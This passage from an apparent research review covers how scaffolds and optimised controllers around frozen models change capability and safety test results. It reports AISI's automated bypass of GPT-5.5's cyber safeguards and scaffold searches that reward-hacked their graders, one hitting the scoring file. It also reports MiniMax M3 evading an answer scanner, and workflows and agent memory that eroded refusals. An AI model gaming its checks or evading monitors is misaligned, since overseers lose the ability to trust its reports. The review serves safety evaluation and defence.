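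*Maestro* (2026), which trains a controller over a set of frozen models, argues that harmful behaviours in those models are "inherited rather than amplified", though the controller may make them easier to trigger systematically. That seems right for behaviours that one model can carry out alone, but the 81% is new for a task divided between models.

An estimated ceiling on a model's ability therefore seems defensible for a short period and for tasks where evaluators have tried many scaffolds, seen scores level off along several lines of improvement, and found no missing step that a plausible tool or rival model could supply. Few published tests meet all of these conditions.

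### OpenAI's rules for outside evaluators

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 for third-party evaluators starts from the claim that a test is supposed to support. It distinguishes three, and each calls for a different scaffold:

| Claim | Scaffold |
|---|---|
| The system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| System A does better than system B | One shared scaffold, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
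| The safeguards withstand this kind of attack | A setup built for the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question |

A test built for one claim can be poor evidence for another. A shared scaffold is good for comparing two models, but it may lack something that one of them needs. OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated network attacks when the scaffold compacted its history. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute was also largely about whether the official score supported a comparison or a claim about what Sol could do.

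The attacker's scaffold matters when testing safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a method that defeated them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that applied the method automatically throughout a long session. Testers typing prompts by hand might have judged the same safeguards considerably stronger.

If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants reports to describe it as performance under that scaffold and budget, not as the model's limit. It wants evaluators who have pushed the score as far as they can to call the result a lower bound. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once. It considers a scaffold optimised for each task and system ideal but currently impractical.

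The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. A trained scaffold could make this problem worse, because the search for a better scaffold favors any shortcut that raises the score.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is useful when successes are rare because a low success rate alone can make a capability look negligible. If an attempt costs $20 and works 2% of the time, an attacker who can tell when it has worked pays $1,000 per success on average.

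The guidance makes tests easier to interpret, but its standard for capability claims is a setup that a capable user would reasonably use. That standard describes users at the time of the test, so a developer who wants the result to hold for another year still has to choose δ.

### How the safety frameworks allow for later scaffolds

The large developers have written frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. In early versions, they tried to build in a safety margin by testing often. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and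 after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised a safety buffer large enough to last until the next round of tests.

By the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, one good technique could provide a gain equal to that whole interval of compute. The three-month time limit was the more useful safeguard against new scaffolds, provided that the evaluators tried them.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies on Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, contents and external review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees,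 the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers could well ask which scaffolds the company tried. But a new scaffold can appear the day after a report, in which case how soon the next report comes matters more than how good the last one was.

OpenAI comes closest to admitting that a test can't establish the most a model can do. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lists developing better elicitation methods among its research aims. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which the company treats any one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound. That is the right way to read such a test, but it doesn't tell the company how much to add to the measured result. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because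 its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

Another option is to make a claim about one system instead of everything people could build with the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, that uses Gemini 2.5 to change software. RobotCorp's safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough, covers the model together with the company's own scaffold and permissions, not Gemini 2.5 as supplied. The safety case should also record how the system can change during the period the claim covers.

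Company B could write a case like that for the hospital's product and let it expire whenever somebody retrains the controller, but Company A can't, because it sells its model to customers whose scaffolds it will never see.

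## Do safety results for a model hold once it is in a scaffold?

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, while other safety tests measure what it tends to do, for example whether it gives biased answers, flatters the user or helps with a harmful request. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" in this second sense and reduces it to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

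When a model is in a scaffold, the scaffold determines that input. It may shorten the user's request, split it up or surround it with other instructions. If the hospital's controller sends Company A's model only a request to list a patient's medicines, the model can list them correctly and the discharge letter can still be dangerous, because no step included a check for interactions. Most published safety scores come from giving questions directly to a bare model, so they may not hold once the model is in a scaffold.

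### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to the same models with and without a scaffold. The models, in their versions of February 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe |
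|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct option, which is "unknown" when the passage doesn't settle the question |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | The true option |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 500 | Answering 375 harmless requests and refusing 125 harmful ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | The option that doesn't simply agree with the user's stated views |

All but the refusal benchmark are multiple-choice. Each model answered directly, with one call and no scaffold, and then in three simple scaffolds:

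- **ReAct** is the kind of simple loop that METR uses, limited here to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
- **The critic scaffold** has the model answer, then has the same model, under a different prompt, check the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call. The final call includes the original question, but the worker calls in between contain only their own sub-questions.

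This produced 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and committed to treating differences within 2 points as equivalent. Without such a margin, a study can find "no significant difference" just because it is too small to detect one. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum to the registration and kept the old ones as a control.

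### Small averages, large changes

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The critic had a small effect on average but larger effects on some tests. It raised the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 87.6% and sycophancy resistance by 2.1 points. On BBQ questions with a clear answer in the passage, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while on questions without one it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic seems to have made models more reluctant to commit to an answer, which helps only when the passage doesn't contain a clear one. Biased answers and overcautious ones both lower the BBQ score, though the difference would matter to a hospital.

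The models also differed from each other. These are the shares of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's view, in percent:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
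| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce changed the overall figure by 0.4 points, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. Someone choosing between the two by direct score would see Opus ahead by 38 points, although its lead under map-reduce is only 2.4 points.

Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions. Each item in this benchmark describes a user, and a model that splits up the item may copy the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus copied them on about half of the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's view 46.0% of the time when it left these details out, which is close to its direct score, and 18.7% of the time when it copied them. The corresponding figures for Llama 4 were 35.8% and 12.4%. Splitting the task may therefore have helped Llama 4 by keeping the user's opinions out of most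 of its calls.

Gringras found this correlation after the fact, and the items with copied details may be the ones more likely to elicit sycophancy anyway. DeepSeek copied such details more often than any other model, on 58% of items, and lost only 4.2 points.

### Where the answer options went

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, by 19.3 points, and on BBQ, by about 8. An invented question in the style of BBQ shows how this can happen. A passage mentions a grandfather and a grandson outside a phone shop, and the model must say who was struggling with an app: (A) the grandfather, (B) the grandson or (C) not enough information. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is C.

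Under map-reduce, the model might write the sub-question "Which of the two was probably struggling with the app?" The worker call includes that question but not the answer options. It returns "the grandfather", which is a reasonable response to a question that asks for a guess. The final call includes option C, but also a confident intermediate answer that matches option A.

Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers were present in 75 of the inputs to the first step, which splits up the task, though some of the questions had no options to begin with. The markers were present in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

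Gringras then built a version that added the options to every worker call, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions each, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe answers:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
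| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across all five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers and the repair recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. It recovered almost all of the lost answers for Opus and none for Llama 4.

#### A flaw in the test or in the system?

In an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". On this view, map-reduce had turned a multiple-choice test into a different test rather than making the models less safe.

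A separate experiment seemed to support this. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Without the answer options, the safe share rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. The ranking of models on sycophancy also changed. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), while Opus did best in free answers (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). Part of these gaps may come from the grading, because software matched the letters chosen in multiple choice, but another language model judged the free answers.

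However, removing the options raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA in the format experiment, while map-reduce, which also removes them, lowered scores on both. This is probably because every call in the format experiment contained the full question, and the grader accepted any sensible answer. Under map-reduce, the workers answered fragments, and a last call had to convert the pieces back into a letter. The paper's current version, from October, is more careful than the post and no longer claims to separate the effect of format from other causes. Restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions, so even the 60% isn't a clean estimate.

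Users rarely supply lettered options, so some of the 7.3-point drop probably would not appear outside a test. But the drop is more than a measurement error, because ordinary requests also contain limits that can be lost in the same way. Suppose the hospital's template says to write "not recorded" when a dose is missing from the notes. If the controller passes on only "What dose of warfarin does the patient take?", the model does not receive the instruction that allows it to answer "not recorded".

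#### The wording of a review step

Lost answer options can't explain the critic's results, because the critic scaffold keeps the question whole. Gringras therefore tested chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions, using 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA. With neutral instructions, no model's BBQ accuracy differed from its direct score by more than 4 points. With instructions to search rigorously for bias, BBQ accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On questions with a clear answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

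An instruction such as "review this answer for bias" can make answers worse, even though it looks harmless in a list of safety features. The instructions in the prompts mattered much more than the number of calls.

### How 0.5% of the variance can hide 47.5 points

Scaffold type explains 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that scaffolds barely affect safety.

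The figure is small partly because each answer counts as either 0 or 1, so most of the variation is between individual answers. Take two scaffolds with safe shares of 80% and 70% over equally many answers. Each is 5 points from the average, so the variance between them is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance of all the answers is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The scaffold then explains 1.3% of the variance, even though one scaffold produces ten more unsafe answers per hundred than the other. (Bulut's much larger shares for scaffolds divide up the ability of whole systems, so they aren't comparable.)

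Averaging also cancels out changes in opposite directions, such as those of Opus and Llama 4. The widest gap between scaffolds for one model on one benchmark was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA. It scored 9.7 points higher with the critic than when used directly, and 37.8 points lower with map-reduce.

Gringras estimates that a combined safety score for each model has a reliability of only 0.251 under these conditions, on the same scale that Hardy and colleagues use, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The score could therefore be useless or rather good, so a high average does not give a company grounds to release a model.

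### How far to trust these numbers

The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks because Gringras's version queried the model again only after a tool call, and only about a quarter of the runs contained one. The other runs were close to a direct answer with a different prompt. The scaffold also never exposed the model to the text and opportunities for unsafe actions that an agent encounters when it searches the web or edits files.

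Map-reduce may not have to score as badly as it did in Gringras's version. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, that version lost 28 points compared with neutral prompting. A map-reduce chain built in LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost only 4, and its workers also received the original question. The sample is small, but two products called "map-reduce" could differ this much because of what one function copies into a prompt.

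Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main tool for building the test software and one of the six models tested. It had the second-highest direct score, 85.2%, after Gemini's 89.6%, which didn't include the sycophancy questions. An earlier Claude model wrote those questions. Small choices about prompts and answer extraction could have favoured Opus without anybody noticing. When Gringras left Opus out, the map-reduce effect shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, while the effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant. This check removes the influence of Opus's own scores, but only a replication with independently built software could rule out a bias in the software.

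The grading could have produced false findings as well. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords. When Gringras switched to a language model as judge, as the registered plan had required, four of five exploratory findings proved to be reversed, exaggerated or artificial. For instance, the estimated rate at which sub-calls leaked harmful information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. In a side experiment, code meant to extract the letter of the chosen option instead picked up the word "I" from sentences like "I can determine that...". This error widened the measured gap between two agent frameworks to 48 points, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15.

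Some main figures have also changed between versions. The gap between BBQ's two formats was 16.2 points in the post and is now 4.8 in the paper. The reliability of a combined score was exactly zero and is now 0.251. The 7.3-point effect of map-reduce and the opposite movements of Opus and Llama 4 stayed the same, so readers can be more confident in them than in the exact size of the format effect.

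The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. Gringras did not test deception, help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it is unknown whether scores for those are equally sensitive to the scaffold.

### From answers to actions

In these experiments an unsafe result is a bad answer, but an agent can also do harm by deleting a file or sending a message. Some research on agents finds larger effects than Gringras does. Gringras cites Yin and colleagues, who used 750 tasks to test embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. They found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Gringras also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training on chat-like prompts did not prevent misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks. Safe behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely with tools.

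Even when the agent itself is tested, its behavior in the tests can differ from its behavior in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests for agents with similar situations in production. In the tests, the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in production, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

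How a model interprets the test's purpose seems to help explain the gaps, which were largest for models that most often stated a wrong guess about that purpose. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted the score substantially, in opposite directions.

Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that testing a model in the customer's scaffold may not be enough, although they did not compare types of scaffold. An evaluator can copy the scaffold exactly and still set a task that the agent misreads as a test of something else. The scaffold's prompts could plausibly encourage this misreading, for example if they stress finishing the job no matter what.

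### What carries over to trained scaffolds

Gringras's three scaffolds were fixed programs that were not produced by search or training against a score. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about trained scaffolds.

The inference is stronger for some features than for others. Sakana AI's Conductor also splits up tasks for its workers, so it can lose information just as map-reduce did. Searches over scaffold code rewrite the prompts, and a change in wording alone moved one model's BBQ scores by 22 points.

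The size and even the direction of the effect are harder to infer. A search that used BBQ as its score would probably restore the answer options that workers need, because doing so raises the score. A search for cheap, quick answers might remove the options to save tokens. Results from hand-written scaffolds can't show which happens more often, but they do show that a scaffold can change a model's safety score, and that a scaffold that is safe with one model may not be safe with another.

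### Testing the system people will use

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to start from what could go wrong in a particular deployment, since the same weakness takes different forms in different deployments. A bare model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on that model could invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments could issue the wrong refund or claim to have issued one when it hasn't.

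The test environment should then resemble the real one, including how outside tools connect and respond and any memory of earlier sessions, which a test that starts fresh each time would miss. Tools can also return garbled output or stop working. To test for an outage, the hospital's evaluators could make Company C's drug database unavailable for some of the test letters and check whether the system warns the doctor or writes the letter as if the drugs had no interactions. They would need to keep this test isolated from the live patient records.

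Singapore AISI wants evaluators to grade both an agent's result and the steps it took, and to compare what it did with what it reports doing. How strictly to grade the steps depends on the system. If the hospital requires the database check before the letter, evaluators can require that order too. A controller that can choose its own steps should be graded on looser milestones, such as whether the final medicine list is correct, so that it doesn't fail for reaching the right result in an unexpected way.

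Gringras also checks the text that the worker calls receive, which takes little effort for anyone with access to the logs. In the map-reduce runs, words from the benchmark's safety instructions appeared in every worker call, but the step that split up the task ran on a separate prompt without those instructions. An auditor who read only the system prompt would have assumed that the instructions applied throughout.

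Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a pass mark where no general standard exists. Some failures, perhaps including a letter that contains another patient's details, are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the developer has to fix them and test again. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a similar system or people doing the same job. A good average across all letters shouldn't offset an unacceptable failure.

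Results from such specific tests are hard to compare. A score for B's product in this hospital is weak evidence of how the product would perform in a hospital with other templates and records, and Singapore AISI lists shared reporting standards among the unsolved problems. It also recommends keeping a set of test cases to run again after deployment and deciding in advance what should trigger a new round. Retraining the controller is an obvious trigger, but Company B would have to tell the hospital that it had done so.

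## What happens to safety when a scaffold is optimised for something else?

Company B retrained its controller so that doctors would sign more letters without editing them. Training like this can change how often a system causes harm, even if nobody intends it and the main model's weights stay the same. The simplest case involves only a search policy around a frozen model.

### Keeping the best of n answers

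Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in a share p of its answers. A search policy draws n independent answers and keeps the one that a learned scorer rates highest. If the scorer always rates the shortcut above everything else, the system outputs it whenever at least one of the n answers contains it. The probability of that is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each of n independent answers has a probability p of 0.1% of containing the shortcut. If the scorer always rates the shortcut highest, the system outputs it whenever at least one answer contains it, which has a probability of about 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. If the scorer always rates the shortcut lowest, the system outputs it only when all n answers contain it, which has probability pⁿ. With two answers, that is already one in a million.

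Real scorers usually fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of answers that the scorer rates above the shortcut. The system then outputs the shortcut if none of the n answers beats it and at least one contains it:

$$P=(1-q)^n-(1-q-p)^n$$

Setting q to 0 gives the first formula, and setting it to 1 − p gives the second. These are the results for p = 0.1%:

| Answers drawn (n) | Shortcut scores highest | 1% of answers score higher | Shortcut scores lowest |
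|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

In the middle column, the risk peaks at around 95 draws and then falls, because a large enough sample nearly always includes one of the better answers. A safety test run at one value of n can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the risk at another.

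The developer's measured rate of 0.1% was correct in every row. In the hospital, the search policy picks one of four drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts leave out a warning about a drug interaction. If the scorer favours short letters and always rates the drafts without the warning highest, 18.5% of the chosen letters lack it. If it always rates those drafts lowest, about one chosen letter in 160,000 does. Even if Company A had measured the 5% perfectly, it could not have worked out from that figure alone which of these rates the hospital would get.

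#### A bound on the change, but not on the harm

A standard result limits how far this kind of selection can move a system away from its model. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that the system outputs:

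$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If answers can tie in score, this value is an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so drawing ten times as many answers raises it by only 2.3.

Selecting one of n draws can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. With 100 draws, a shortcut that the model takes 0.1% of the time can be selected at most 10% of the time, and an answer that the model never gives can't be selected at all.

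However, the bound measures how much the answers change, not whether they get better or worse, so it is the same for a scorer that always picks the shortcut and one that always avoids it. On its own, it is also very loose, since a divergence of 3.6 would allow a harmful rate of about 62%. It also assumes that the model's prompt stays the same. A search that rewrites the scaffold changes the prompt, which can make the model likely to give an answer it almost never gave before.

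### Searching over workflows and code

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to safety when agents update themselves. One of its experiments closely resembles the selection example. It used AFlow, a method that searches for a better "workflow", the code that arranges calls to a model. The search started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose weights did not change, and ran for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems.

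The best workflow asked for three solutions separately and had a final step choose among them. Shao and colleagues then gave requests for harmful code to both this workflow and the single call. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the single call to 5.6% with the new workflow, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Selection alone could explain a drop of this size. If the three attempts were independent and the final step always chose a non-refusal when one was available, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. The close match with 5.6% may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request tend to resemble each other, especially at the low randomness setting the researchers used. But their logs support the general explanation. The final step favoured detailed solutions, and in one case it chose code that communicated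 with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message to simulate doing so.

An auditor would probably not have found this workflow alarming, because generating three solutions and keeping the best is a common way to improve code. Adding a safety instruction to the final step helped only a little, raising the refusal rate to 13.1% and lowering attack success to 77.5%.

Security can also fall when the search looks only for working code. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, ran several scaffold searches on two benchmarks that test both whether the code works and whether it withstands a known attack. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the code and proposed the changes to the scaffold. The researchers then tried the resulting scaffolds on tasks that differed from those used in the search. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack failed:

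| What the search rewarded | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, different tasks | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 56.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Working code only | 60.0% | 43.3% | 53.6% | 39.3% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 50.0% | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Both, added into one score | 76.7% | 46.7% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| Both, kept separate (Harmony Harness) | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% |

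When the search rewarded only working code, security rose slightly on the tasks used in the search but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on other tasks. Each set had about 30 tasks, so these drops amount to one task and two tasks, which is weak evidence that such searches make code less secure. There is stronger evidence that security gains shrink on unfamiliar tasks. When the search rewarded a combined score for working code and security, security rose by 20 points on SecRepoBench's search tasks but did not rise on the other tasks. The best method kept about half of its security gain on the other tasks.

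Unlike the single-score search, Harmony Harness maintains several scaffolds, each with its own balance between working code and security. It scores each scaffold by whichever goal has the larger weighted shortfall from the best result so far, so a large gain in working code can't compensate for a loss of security. It also separates general methods from tricks specific to one benchmark, so its handling of the two goals probably explains only part of its advantage.

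### Controllers rewarded for accuracy and cost

Suppose a controller has two worker models, and worker 1 refuses 95% of one type of harmful request while worker 2 refuses 40%. Worker 1 may also refuse more of the harmless requests that look similar. If the controller is rewarded only for finished tasks, training will steer all such requests to worker 2. The system then refuses only 40% of the harmful ones, even though both developers reported their refusal rates correctly. Splitting up a task can also weaken refusals, because a worker may not see the task's overall purpose.

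Rewarding low cost can discourage safety checks. Suppose two practice runs both end in a signed letter, but only one includes a check of the drug database. GRPO, the algorithm behind the Conductor and ToolOrchestra, gives the cheaper run a positive advantage and the run with the check a negative one of equal size. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these advantages are the same whether the check costs a cent or a dollar.

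Training keeps the check only if skipping it loses more reward through failures than it saves by avoiding the database query. Suppose each query reduces the reward by 0.02, and doctors notice a missing warning in 1% of letters when the query is skipped. Skipping it then raises the average reward by 0.01 per letter. The missing warnings that doctors don't notice are the dangerous ones, but they don't affect the reward.

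This conclusion follows from the reward formula, not from an experiment. The published results for both controllers mainly cover accuracy and cost, so it is unclear how much safety the controllers lose in practice.

### What an agent remembers

Memory can change a system's behaviour without any change to its weights or code. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past work and adds them to later prompts. They ran it for three rounds on a standard set of software repairs, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The rest of the time, the agent didn't refuse but didn't produce working harmful code either.)

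The repairs were ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience without reflecting on it. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references only, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

In another experiment, seven leading models received a record of past cases and a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. The record contained actions that had earned good feedback before but would now harm the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Several top models chose such harmful actions in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the record. The researchers wrote the records by hand to induce these choices, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in normal use.

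In a smaller test, the agent built up its history through simulated conversations with customers. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Each safety check used only ten questions, but the result suggests that a single reward for a bad decision can affect safety more than a long period of uneventful use.

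Agents can also lose a safeguard when they condense their memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of threats, describes how an attacker could add many near-copies of a safety rule until the software merges or deletes the original. Later versions of the agent then have no record that the rule existed. Routine summarising could plausibly have the same effect without an attacker, if the summarising program rates a warning as unimportant.

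Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average. That is a serious weakness, but there is no earlier measurement to compare it with, so it doesn't show that the agents became less safe over time.

### When the search games its own score

A scaffold search is another form of best-of-n selection, applied to whole scaffolds instead of answers. If 1% of proposed scaffolds contained a trick that inflates the score, a search with 60 independent candidates would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them. In practice the candidates aren't independent, because each builds on earlier ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such candidate can become the parent of many later ones and spread its trick through the search. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read each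 candidate's code, and bars any that appear to use such a trick from becoming parents.

Yu and colleagues found several forms of this problem, known as reward hacking. In the mildest form, the scaffold was overfitted to the practice tasks. One scaffold treated every bug as a certain memory error in text decoding, and another had a fixed list of repairs for a different memory error. These guesses were right often enough to survive the search but were useless elsewhere.

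In the crudest case, the researchers deliberately removed their protections, and the agent directly targeted the file that calculates the score. The reported scores for that run were 100% on every measure.

In the third and most worrying case, the protections were all in place. The program that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any scaffold that didn't lower the share of working code. The resulting scaffold scored perfectly on the 30 search tasks, with every program working and every attack blocked. The starting scaffold had managed both on only 46.7% of them. But when Yu and colleagues inspected the runs, they found that the code was not secure, even though it had met the conditions of a test meant to measure security.

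*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models as designers of scaffolds and looked for reward hacking. Each model could read the practice answers to diagnose failures, but the scaffold it wrote ran in a separate environment without those answers. Because some tasks required web search, the researchers scanned the retrieved text for known benchmark answers instead of blocking the web.

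A model could get past such a scanner by paraphrasing or encoding the text, so Huang and colleagues also had an AI system review the full logs. The scanner had flagged none of the nine, but the AI system found that one of them, MiniMax M3, had evaded it. The researchers set the affected scores to zero.

Reward hacking isn't inevitable, however. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave models nearly unlimited freedom to rewrite the scaffold they ran in, starting from 49 lines of code. The practice tasks came from five quite different benchmarks, which makes narrow tricks less useful. In early trials, the scaffolds accumulated rules that suited only individual tasks, so Xu limited how many lines each round could add. Answers and grading tests entered the environment only after the agent had finished, and reviewers confirmed no cheating in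 any of the reported evaluations.

That is encouraging, but it concerns cheating on tests of ability. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, states that "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". Before accepting a new scaffold, Xu's software checked that the edits stayed within bounds and that the program ran, but it did not check whether the program refused harmful requests.

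### Scaffolds evolved for safety

The same methods can make a system safer when the search also rewards safety. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, searched for scaffolds that resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. GPT-5 diagnosed failures and wrote new scaffolds for a frozen GPT-4o-mini.

A scaffold that blocks everything would be secure but useless, so the search built only on scaffolds that kept at least 80% of the original's successes on every measure of useful work. A second search then looked for new attacks that got past the best scaffolds without disrupting the user's task. The scaffold search resumed with these attacks added to its tests.

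Attack success with GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.4% to 3.0%. The researchers then moved the scaffold, without further changes, to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that had played no part in the search. There, attack success fell from 32.1% to 0.9%. The same model also ran with several defences designed by hand:

| Scaffold around Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Benchmark attacks that worked (of 560) | Searched-for attacks that worked (of 82) |
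|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 180 | 58 |
| Evolved | 39 | 5 | 15 |
| Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 42 | 97 | 41 |
| AgentWatcher | 27 | 1 | 9 |
| ROPE | 27 | 25 | 3 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evolved scaffold has the best balance in this table. It stopped nearly all the benchmark attacks but lost two ordinary tasks, while CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no tasks. The 0.9% failure rate was measured on a new model, but with the same tasks and attacks that had guided the search, so it isn't a general failure rate. The evolved scaffold failed against 15 (18%) of the 82 attacks from the second search, and the search for scaffolds had used those as feedback too. An attacker who keeps adapting to the finished scaffold might succeed more often.

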